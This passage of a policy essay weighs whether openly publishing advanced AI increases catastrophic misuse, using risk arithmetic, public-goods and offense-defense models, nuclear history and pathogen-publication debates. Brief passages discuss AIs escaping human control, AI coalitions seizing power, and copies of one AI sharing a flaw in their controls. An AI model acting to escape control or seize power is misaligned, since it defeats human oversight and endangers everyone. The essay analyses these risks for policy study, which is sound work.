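Bostrom thought the danger might be avoided by a *singleton*, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be an elected world government rather than a company or a dictator, so one can oppose a small group's takeover of the future, as Musk did, and still want a singleton. Bostrom thought openness would make a singleton less likely, because coordination may be easier when fewer actors have advanced AI at the start. But secrecy alone doesn't produce coordination, since a few rival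 companies that hide their work from one another may find it very hard to agree on anything.

A large offensive advantage can be less harmful than a moderate one. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then need expensive armies to deter attack, and any wars are large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This is little reassurance about the organism, because one person could release it, and the ease of the attack would not reduce the damage.

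### Many copies of one AI

Some people hope that having many AIs would help with accidents too, because if one escaped human control, the others could contain it. Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness, because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. He compared them to early modern humans, whose competition with one another did little good for other hominid species.

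If the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one design, they might also all fail in the same way, because they may share a flaw in their controls. Openness makes such copying easier, because laboratories can use one another's code instead of writing their own. A policy meant to produce many independent AIs may therefore produce many similar ones, and Bostrom couldn't say whether it would increase their diversity overall. Even AIs without a shared flaw might interact badly. His example was the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which fairly simple trading programs played a part.

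Bostrom was writing about loss of control, but a shared flaw matters just as much when a person means harm. If Dr. Evil can download the same AI that protects his neighbors, he can attack his own copy as often as he likes without anyone seeing the failed attempts. An attack that works on his copy will probably work on theirs too, so ten million defenders may be as easy to surprise as one.

Bostrom described a world in which many AIs might make people safer. Each AI would have a different goal, none could seize control alone or in a coalition, and they would compete for human customers as companies do. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, he thought, the world might look more like seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the stronger states and human populations as small principalities trying to join the winning coalition.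 He also pointed out that if a balance among AIs keeps people safe, a single developer could balance them more carefully than competing developers could. But a single developer's AIs might be more alike, and so more likely to fail together.

### How many people have to behave

In his reply to the question about Dr. Evil, Altman relied on most people being good. Most people surely are, but the danger depends on how many people with the AI are not, and that number grows as more people get it.

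Suppose, for illustration, that each of N holders of a powerful AI has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of using it to attempt a catastrophe. If the holders act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that gave the risk from the Model T bomb. The table also shows the share of attempts defenders would have to stop to keep the chance of any success near 1 percent.

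| Holders | Average number of attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Share that defense must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | none |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.999% |

The last column follows from the same formula. If defense stops a share s of attempts, each holder's chance of a successful attack falls to p(1 − s). For small risks, the chance of at least one success is then roughly N × p × (1 − s). With ten million holders, N × p is 10, so 1 − s has to be about 0.001 to keep that chance near 1%. Each time the number of holders grows tenfold, the share of attempts that defenders miss has to fall to a tenth of what it was.

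So Altman can be right that most people are good even if wide access to the technology is unsafe. If ten million people hold it and, on average, all but ten do nothing wrong, an attempt is still nearly certain. The risk also grows over time. If p is the chance in one year, a 1 percent risk of success each year adds up to about 40 percent over fifty years.

The numbers change when people don't act independently, since a war or a violent movement might inspire many attempts at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody tries anything, and in the tenth year each holder's chance of trying is one in 100,000. Each holder's average chance per year is still one in a million. With a million holders, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year is about 10 percent instead of 63 percent, but a bad year brings about ten attempts. Defenders who prepared for one attack at a time could be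 overwhelmed. Dependence can also help, since a first attempt may frighten governments into watching everybody more closely, though this wouldn't prevent the first attempt.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows p. If p is one in a billion, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of ten million holders makes an attempt. If p is one in 100,000, the same number of holders would make about a hundred attempts. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, so the table shows how the risk grows with the number of holders, but not how large the risk is.

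The value of p may also change as access spreads. The first thousand holders of a technology may be professionals whose employers have vetted them, while the ten-millionth may be anybody. However, p covers only attempts, and many people who attempt something terrible lack the skill to carry it out.

### Three ways of sharing protection

Spreading AI adds defenders as well as attackers. Whether the extra defenders help depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this question for public goods, which benefit a whole community no matter who pays for them. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. He added two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under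 the *best-shot* rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, because one success is enough for everyone.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the three rules to computer security and explained them with city walls. In one case, the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined effort. In another, attackers can climb over the lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. In the third, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so its safety depends on the best builder.

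In Varian's model, people weigh the burden of their own effort against what they personally gain from a system that works. When efforts add up, or when only the best one counts, reliability depends on the person with the most to gain relative to that burden, and the others leave the work to that person. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the person with the least to gain relative to the burden. A larger group is likely to include both a more motivated defender and a less motivated one, so adding people makes the system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

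An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a system holds with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts. Each person gains 1 if it holds and loses c per unit of effort, with values of c spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person deciding alone stops when more effort would lose them more than it gains, which leaves the system with a 1 − c chance of holding. If efforts add up, the person with the lowest c determines the outcome, and if the weakest link decides, the person with the highest c does. With nine people, the system holds on average 90 percent of the time in the first case and 10 percent in the second. With 99 people, the figures are 99 percent and 1 percent. This result comes from the differences between people, and if everyone had the same c, adding more of them would change nothing.

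Hirshleifer found that, compared with when efforts add up, people undersupply the good less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. This is compatible with Varian's finding because it concerns how close people come to the best level the group could reasonably reach, not how high that level is. People come closer under the weakest-link rule because they have a good reason to do their part when everything fails without them. The level may still be low, because raising it takes effort from everyone.

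Altman's suggestion that people who can synthesize diseases can perhaps synthesize vaccines is partly a best-shot argument, since only one team has to find a vaccine. But making and delivering it takes the combined work of many people, and the disease may persist in places that can't deliver it. The many-AIs reply also has a free-rider problem. Musk wanted each AI to serve an individual's will, and most individuals would probably use theirs for their own business and assume that somebody else was watching for Dr. Evil.

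Laws can correct some of this. In Varian's model, when reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, fining whoever can prevent failure most cheaply raises effort to the right level. Under the weakest-link rule, courts can set a standard of care and make anyone who falls short of it pay for the damage. These rules give careless people a financial reason to take more care, but they do little to stop someone who wants the system to fail.

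### What happens when both sides get more

The founders imagined a world in which attackers and defenders both had a great deal of AI. Security scholars had often described the offense–defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1, and $6 million should beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, extending a wall from half of a border to all of it much more than doubles the wall's value, because attackers can no longer walk around it.

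Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and closes D of them at random. The attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker keeps about 9. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps about 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps that an attacker can concentrate on and large ones eventually cover the whole front.

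They gave four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- An attack fails at any point that the defender has fully covered.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and filling the sky with them would make them get in one another's way. If interceptors stop 90 percent of the missiles aimed at a ship, and both sides fire ten, about one gets through. If both sides fire a thousand, about a hundred do. The attacker's advantage then grows without limit as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defense against drone swarms might eventually do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but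 they were far from certain. They left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result isn't evidence about Bostrom's organism.

Even where defense gains in the end, the gain may come too late to matter if a single successful attack is enough for disaster. In the software model, when each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. The attacker is much worse off than when each side had found 50, but he needs only one flaw. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the contest and that the defender closes each flaw as soon as he finds it, whereas real defenders have to write a fix and get people to install it.

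Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But defenders who use similar tools also duplicate one another's work. If fifty defenders each find a different random tenth of the flaws, together they miss only about half of one percent. If all fifty run the same AI and find the same tenth, they miss 90 percent, and an attacker with a slightly different tool could find many of those.

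### The best case for the founders

The founders could have made a better argument than the one they gave Levy. In the example with ten million holders, about ten people attempt a catastrophe and nearly ten million would like to stop them. The defenders have more money and computers. They can work openly, hire experts, share what they learn and call the police, while the attackers have to hide. If Bostrom was right that openness makes computing power count for more, then openness favors governments and large companies over a lone attacker.

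Enough defenders working together can protect themselves even when defense takes far more work than attack. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of an AI's time and a defense that protects everybody takes 100,000 hours. Divided among ten million AI owners, the defense takes 36 seconds each. But if every owner has to do 100 hours of separate work, the total is a billion hours, and anyone who skips it may let the attacker in. The founders' argument is therefore strong only when defenders can solve a problem once and share the answer.

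Three layers of defense that each stop 90 percent of attempts will together stop 99.9 percent, provided that they fail independently. A community might notice suspicious preparations, block the attack and limit the damage afterward. But if all three layers rely on copies of one AI, the same trick may get through all of them.

People also have a great deal at stake. Varian modeled a contest in which the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. What matters is how burdensome effort is for each side relative to what that side stands to gain or lose. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. Otherwise the defender has to work as hard as he can, and the attacker tries to keep him at that level. Most people value their lives very highly, which favors defense, but someone who wants to end the world may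 value that very highly too.

This shows that an attack can cost less than the defense against it and still fail, though not that defenders will win against every harm. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if protection is very expensive even for a large, rich population, or too slow for their wealth to help.

### Four questions to ask about a harm

Arguing about "AI misuse" in general is therefore not very useful, because the answer may be different for fraud, a computer virus and an epidemic. Four questions help to tell such cases apart.

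1. **Is one success enough for mass harm?** If not, defenders can lose sometimes, learn from it and repair the damage. If so, they have to stop nearly every attempt, and the share they may miss shrinks as the number of holders grows.
2. **Does defense arrive in time?** A harm that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month and only 32-fold in fifteen days. AI that speeds up the design of a remedy helps less if people still need weeks to make and deliver it.
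3. **Does protection grow as more defenders get AI?** It does if their efforts add up or if one good answer serves everyone. It may not if the least careful person decides the outcome, or if every defender's AI has the same flaw.
4. **What bottleneck remains?** A bottleneck is something an attacker still needs after getting the knowledge, such as material, equipment or practical skill. If only one would-be attacker in a thousand can get past it, it reduces the danger as much as a defense that stops 99.9 percent of attempts.

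The many-AIs reply works for harms such as phone fraud with an AI that imitates the voices of relatives. This fraud looks offense-dominant when only the criminal has AI, because his victims have no good way to detect the imitation. Wider access removes much of his advantage. If several companies have AI too, banks and telephone networks can screen calls for their customers, and if everyone has it, each phone can do its own screening. Each successful fraud costs one family its savings, and the defenders learn from it.

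The answers are the opposite for Alexander's Model T bomb. One explosion is enough, nobody can respond in time, a second bomb protects no one, and the parts are in every garage. The bomb is offense-dominant whether one person, several people or everyone has the instructions. If one person has them, safety depends on that person's character and care. Several people might be able to watch one another, but if a million have the instructions, somebody will probably set off a bomb.

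For other harms, the advantage may shift between attackers and defenders more than once as access to AI spreads. When several groups have AI, attackers may already be finding gaps that defenders have not yet covered, so this stage could be more dangerous than either a monopoly or universal access. Bottlenecks also affect N in the formula. If an attack requires a laboratory that only a few thousand people can use, N is those few thousand, even if a billion people have the AI, until AI or cheaper equipment makes the laboratory unnecessary.

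## What the history of nuclear weapons shows about the comparison

Like Alexander's Model T bomb, a real nuclear weapon does enormous damage at once and protects nobody. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever owned one. This is largely because a real bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make, while the Model T bomb was made from engine parts.

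The comparison between open-sourcing advanced AI and handing out nuclear weapons involves many features, some of which match closely and others poorly.

| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Openly published AI |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one use | Enough to destroy a city | Usually none, possibly very great |
| Needs besides knowledge | Plutonium or enriched uranium | A computer, plus whatever the particular attack requires |
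| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Holders | Nine states in 2019 | Anyone who downloads it |
| Tracing an attacker | Fairly easy if a state attacks | Often hard |
| Deterrence | States fear retaliation | Some holders fear nothing |
| Peaceful uses | Almost none for the bomb, several for reactors | Most uses |
| Use in defense | Only as a threat | Can find and repair weaknesses |

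The rows on peaceful uses and defense help OpenAI's founders. The rows on copying, tracing and deterrence help their critics.

### How the knowledge spread

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish research on it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the researcher Katja Grace judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best.

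The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb during the Second World War, was heavily guarded, but Soviet spies still got its secrets. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without spies, so even perfect secrecy might have gained the United States little time. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that AI laboratories shouldn't put off safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, because even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, their main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. This is a problem for Sutskever's plan to share less as advanced AI came nearer.

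By the 1960s a good deal of nuclear physics was public. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began the Nth Country Experiment. The experiment tested whether a country with modest resources could design a credible bomb without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, collected the surviving records.

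The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's facial expression whether an idea was right. The wartime scientists had been older and more distinguished, but the new physicists, unlike them, knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research to read.

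They chose to design the harder of the two kinds of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the bomb, so the "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a Livermore weapon designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the one at Hiroshima. A State Department notice called the design workable.

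Others were less sure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a critique by two scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, in the original report. The laboratory's own calculations, which used computer programs the young physicists didn't have, differed from some of theirs. Eby and Germain thought the physicists had no good grounds for confidence in the size of the explosion. The historian Alex Wellerstein has pointed out that the summary report never implies that anyone but the physicists expected the design to work as planned. Censors removed most of the technical content, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

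The popular story that a few students worked out the atomic bomb at the library is therefore too simple. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also said most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than a few pieces of paper. Still, even if Eby and Germain were right, three beginners used public sources to reach a serious design in about three years.

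They never had any plutonium, however. According to an appendix to their report, producing it would be the major expense of a small country's bomb. The appendix estimated that the plant would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. It would also need several hundred employees, whereas only two or three people had worked on the design at any time.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together without access to classified documents. In March a federal judge forbade the magazine to publish it. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed a letter containing similar information, and the article appeared that November. Anyone who wanted to use it to build a bomb still needed scarce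 materials, and nobody has shown that it enabled any country to do so.

Design information can still be harmful. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of public works that the Livermore physicists consulted. Each work may be harmless on its own, but the list would save a bomb builder the time needed to find the useful ones. The National Security Archive, which works to get documents released, found it hard to dispute that such information deserves special protection, though it called access to fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) the most significant barrier.

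### Why bombs stayed rare

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* recounts that his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell, perhaps to a fifth of what it had been. Of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

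The difficulty of obtaining fissile material doesn't explain all of these cases. Japan and Germany could have afforded to make it, but they had American protection, and both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Rich countries largely chose restraint, while lack of material mainly held back poorer states and private groups. The need for material also made the rich countries' promises easier to check, because inspectors can measure a reactor's fuel but can't inspect physicists' knowledge.

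Bostrom mentions two private groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Neither got a nuclear weapon. Lack of effort may explain part of this, since the political scientist John Mueller reported that al-Qaeda set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

American officials had recognized the importance of material early. In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, contains their plan.

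The bomb required a vast scientific and industrial effort, and the consultants thought people were wrong to believe that it depended on "a few simple, static secrets". It also required uranium, the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the other metal that worried the consultants, was useful only to someone who already had uranium. Rich deposits of both occurred only under special geological conditions, so an authority would have a limited number of places to watch. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult.

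The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and keep surveying for new deposits. It would have a monopoly on every dangerous activity, from mining to research on explosives. The consultants did not think anyone could stop people from learning nuclear physics, because the thirst to know could not be "policed" out of existence. They also did not think a large force of inspectors could enforce a ban on all atomic energy.

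The consultants also proposed leaving safe activities open to everyone. They counted an activity as safe if, even with very little supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to an atomic weapon, whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers in medicine and small research reactors passed easily. Some power stations could pass too, but only if they ran on material from dangerous plants that the authority controlled. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power could be open to private or national enterprise. They added that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as the technology changed.

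Bernard Baruch presented a version of their plan to the United Nations in 1946, but it failed. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The study also concludes that the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Scarce material made control feasible, but control also required governments to want it.

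### A world without the bottleneck

Alexander's hypothetical bomb removes this bottleneck. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had worried about the same thing fifteen years earlier. As a graduate student, Joy had distributed his own software to other programmers, including what became Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, so he did not oppose sharing in general.

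Joy (2000) wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* that building a nuclear weapon had required both protected information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Biological and chemical weapons had also tended to require large-scale work. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals could cause great harm with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also thought these technologies were worse than the bomb because an organism or robot that copies itself can spread, while a bomb explodes only once.

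Joy was making a forecast, and Frank's remark about how hard it is to transfer understanding is a reason to doubt that written knowledge would ever be enough by itself. A person may need years of laboratory practice as well as the right article. How much of that practice AI could replace is a separate question, and the answer depends on the weapon.

Bostrom imagined what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In his thought experiment, Szilard realizes that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He wants other physicists to stop publishing, but few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret.

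Suppose the US government believes him and closes the physics departments. The students wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Foreign scientists discover it independently. After a few cities are destroyed, the government confiscates glass and batteries, but people have hidden some, and broken glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, informers and police watch everybody, and anyone caught with forbidden materials may be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

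In this story, hundreds of people who each destroy a city are enough to destroy civilization. Bostrom calls people who would do such a thing, even if they stood to lose a great deal, "the apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks every large population contains some of them.

The story sounds far-fetched because real bombs are so expensive, but the expense doesn't come from the energy they release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculated that a kiloton of explosive energy would cost around $50,000 as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen also imagined a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and with magnesium where Earth has sand. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so one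 hot enough spark could set the whole surface alight, and the inhabitants wouldn't know this until they had learned a lot of chemistry.

The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage, but that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, poisons, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. His request for data is reasonable. Nielsen's planet illustrates how a trend might not appear before the disaster, but if a danger gives no warning, nobody has evidence for it either. Bostrom thought it would be unreasonable to feel confident that no such technology exists, but he didn't claim that one does.

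### Deterrence between states and among millions of people

Alexander wrote that several countries had the bomb and things were "pretty okay", and a reader answered that the world had been lucky. Political scientists had debated this for decades. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that a slow spread of the bomb to more states might make war rarer. He reasoned that leaders sometimes start conventional wars because they think they can win with losses they could bear, but nobody can easily believe this about a nuclear war. He also argued that even a small arsenal is enough to deter an enemy if part of it would survive the first attack.

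Scott Sagan replied that armed forces, not perfectly rational leaders, look after the weapons. Officers may favor attacking a rival before it can arm. They may neglect to protect their own missiles, follow routines that cause accidents, and hide the accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he documented a series of close calls in the American arsenal, which had more money and experience behind it than a new nuclear state's would. He and Waltz debated the matter in a joint book in 1995.

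Eighty-one years without nuclear war can't settle their dispute. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1 percent, a run this long would still happen about 44 percent of the time. Even at 3 percent, it would happen about 8 percent of the time. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it is consistent with both a tiny risk and one most people would find alarming.

Deterrence has also varied in strength. Bostrom notes that neither superpower had a reasonably secure ability to strike back until the mid-1960s, and that American war plans before then leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Submarines helped because nobody could find them all. If they had been easy to track, the Cold War might have been far more dangerous, even with the same number of nuclear states.

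Waltz and Sagan were writing about governments, not private individuals. Waltz's argument requires an attacker who has something to lose, expects to be identified, and believes the victim can hit back. A government has cities and borders, and its missiles can be traced to where they were launched, but someone who has downloaded an AI may have no known address, leave few traces, and not mind dying.

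The number of holders matters too. Nine states that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year produce a combined risk of about 0.9 percent. With ten million people, each a thousandth as likely to attempt a catastrophe, an attempt within the year is almost certain. If the threat of punishment deterred 99 percent of would-be attackers, the average number of attempts would fall from ten a year to 0.1. That still means about a 10 percent chance of an attempt each year, and the people who ignore the threat are likely to be the most determined.

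Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the same distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hatz describes. For rival states, they proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligent AI can expect others to sabotage its AI infrastructure. For rogue actors, they proposed prevention, including guarding advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models. Sabotage is a plausible threat against a huge data center but much less plausible against a million people with their own copies of a model.

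### Where the comparison breaks down

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) gave three reasons for rejecting the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argued against governing AI through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

They first argued that AI is useful across the whole economy and that even armed forces mostly use it for things other than weapons. They allowed that it might help unskilled people acquire weapons of mass destruction, but wrote in June 2025 that nobody yet knew whether this danger was real or hypothetical. Having more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons.

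This is a serious problem for the 2015 objection. Alexander's group could only have mailed out the Model T bomb to prevent a monopoly, because the bomb was useful only as a weapon. Keeping an AI from everybody prevents attacks, but it also prevents people from using the AI for medical research, tutoring and ordinary office work. These benefits may be worth some risk, as they are for cars and electricity.

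Generality also makes the dangerous uses harder to separate from the rest. Lilienthal's consultants could open half of atomic power to the public because a medical tracer can't become a bomb, whoever owns it. The same general-purpose AI may help both a chemistry student and a poisoner, so its safety depends on the user's intentions, which the 1946 test tried to avoid relying on.

Horowitz and Kahn also argued that AI has no input that a few countries can control as they control plutonium. Its nearest equivalent is computing power, and they doubted that controls on chips would hold for long. Software can be copied and shared indefinitely. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a system like the nuclear one would fail for AI, because such a system works as a cartel, and a cartel needs something that outsiders can't get elsewhere.

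If AI has no controllable input like uranium, international control may be less practical, but publication looks more dangerous and it becomes more important to think before publishing. Physicists could publish so much because the uranium remained under guard. Without an equivalent for AI, releasing a dangerous system gives users everything they need to run it, though an attack may still require something scarce.

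Their last reason was that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even the crudest bomb transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. They accepted that superintelligence might change this if it gave its creator a lasting lead. Gradual improvement supports the many-AIs reply, because someone with a slightly weaker AI may still be able to defend themselves. It matters less for a specific weapon, because an AI's help may at some point become good enough to build it.

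AI can protect people directly, and this difference from nuclear weapons helps the founders' argument most. An AI may find a flaw in a computer system and help repair it before anyone attacks, whereas a bomb's owner can only threaten to retaliate. The value of this protection depends on the attack.

The comparison still has defenders. Hatz argued that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ a great deal, because it supplies words and theories for describing rivalry, shows which past policies to avoid, and lets people discuss proposals that would otherwise seem too radical. She pointed out that people also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends a narrower use. It concedes that no historical analogy captures everything about AI, but chooses nuclear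 arms control on the grounds that advances in military AI pose risks on a similar scale and that AI researchers already understand the idea of deterrence. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that an openly published AI is like a nuclear bomb in every house.

### Which version of the objection survives

Nuclear history has some bearing on Alexander's argument about accidents. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't. The first test, in 1945, confirmed them. But in 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and it released 15. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that we may count ourselves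 lucky that this calculation was wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere.

So a careful, well-funded team can make a large mistake about something it has built itself, as Alexander feared. The history gives less support to his belief that secrecy leaves careful people enough time. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. They might well have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Their project was almost as closed as possible, but they were still in a race. The accident argument also depends on whether AI will have a hard takeoff and whether anyone will solve the control problem, and nothing in the nuclear record shows either.

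As a general claim, the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails, because most uses of AI are harmless and some are protective. The history even gives some support to openness, since much of the knowledge about the bomb became public and the bombs remained rare, but that depended on weapons-grade uranium being hard to obtain. The misuse argument still holds for a particular harm if open AI would supply the last scarce thing an attacker needs, if other people's AIs couldn't prevent or contain the result, and if the threat of punishment wouldn't deter everyone willing to try.

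How much harm a weapon must do to threaten civilization depends on how easy it is to make. Bostrom compares two cases in which it takes five semi-skilled people a year to make a weapon. In one, they produce a single bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive in such a world, though well-funded terrorists would be a much greater threat. In the other, they produce a disease that can kill billions after a single release. He expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, since only one group would have to succeed.

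## Engineered pathogens: does the attacker keep the advantage?

A contagious disease is the closest real equivalent to the organism Bostrom imagined, because it is easy to release and very hard to stop. One release of a sufficiently deadly and contagious disease could kill millions of people, so defenders can't rely on learning from a first attack. Most biological weapons are less dangerous because they harm only the people directly exposed to them. For highly deadly and contagious diseases, the founders' reply depends on whether a defense can arrive in time, whether it improves when more people have AI, and what an attacker still lacks with an AI's help.

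### A hundred days

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. If an outbreak doubles every five days, it doubles 20 times in 100 days, and one infection becomes about a million.

The 100 days start when somebody recognizes the threat, some time after the first infection. If doctors recognize the disease when 1,000 people have caught it, a vaccine that is ready on schedule arrives when about a billion have. If they recognize it 25 days earlier, at 32 infections, the number is about 34 million. No real outbreak grows this steadily, because frightened people stay at home and the disease runs out of people to infect. But a delay of a few weeks in recognizing the disease can matter more than the quality of the vaccine.

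Judging by Covid-19, AI would save little time by designing vaccines faster. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorized the vaccine 342 days after publication. Almost all of that time went on trials, manufacturing and review, so an AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days. AI may also shorten the other stages, such as by predicting which candidates will fail. But trials still have to wait for volunteers' bodies to respond, and somebody has to make and deliver the doses.

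An attacker may also need years to prepare, but he can do so before anyone else knows they need a defense.

### The fights over publishing

Biologists had argued about openness for a decade before OpenAI existed. In October 2005, scientists published the complete genome of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Bill Joy, who had warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" five years earlier, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil responded in a New York Times article, "Recipe for Destruction". They called the publication "extremely foolish" because they considered the genome essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that making and releasing the virus would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a design, because it would take no plutonium or enriched uranium. They wanted international agreement to limit such publications and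 a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses.

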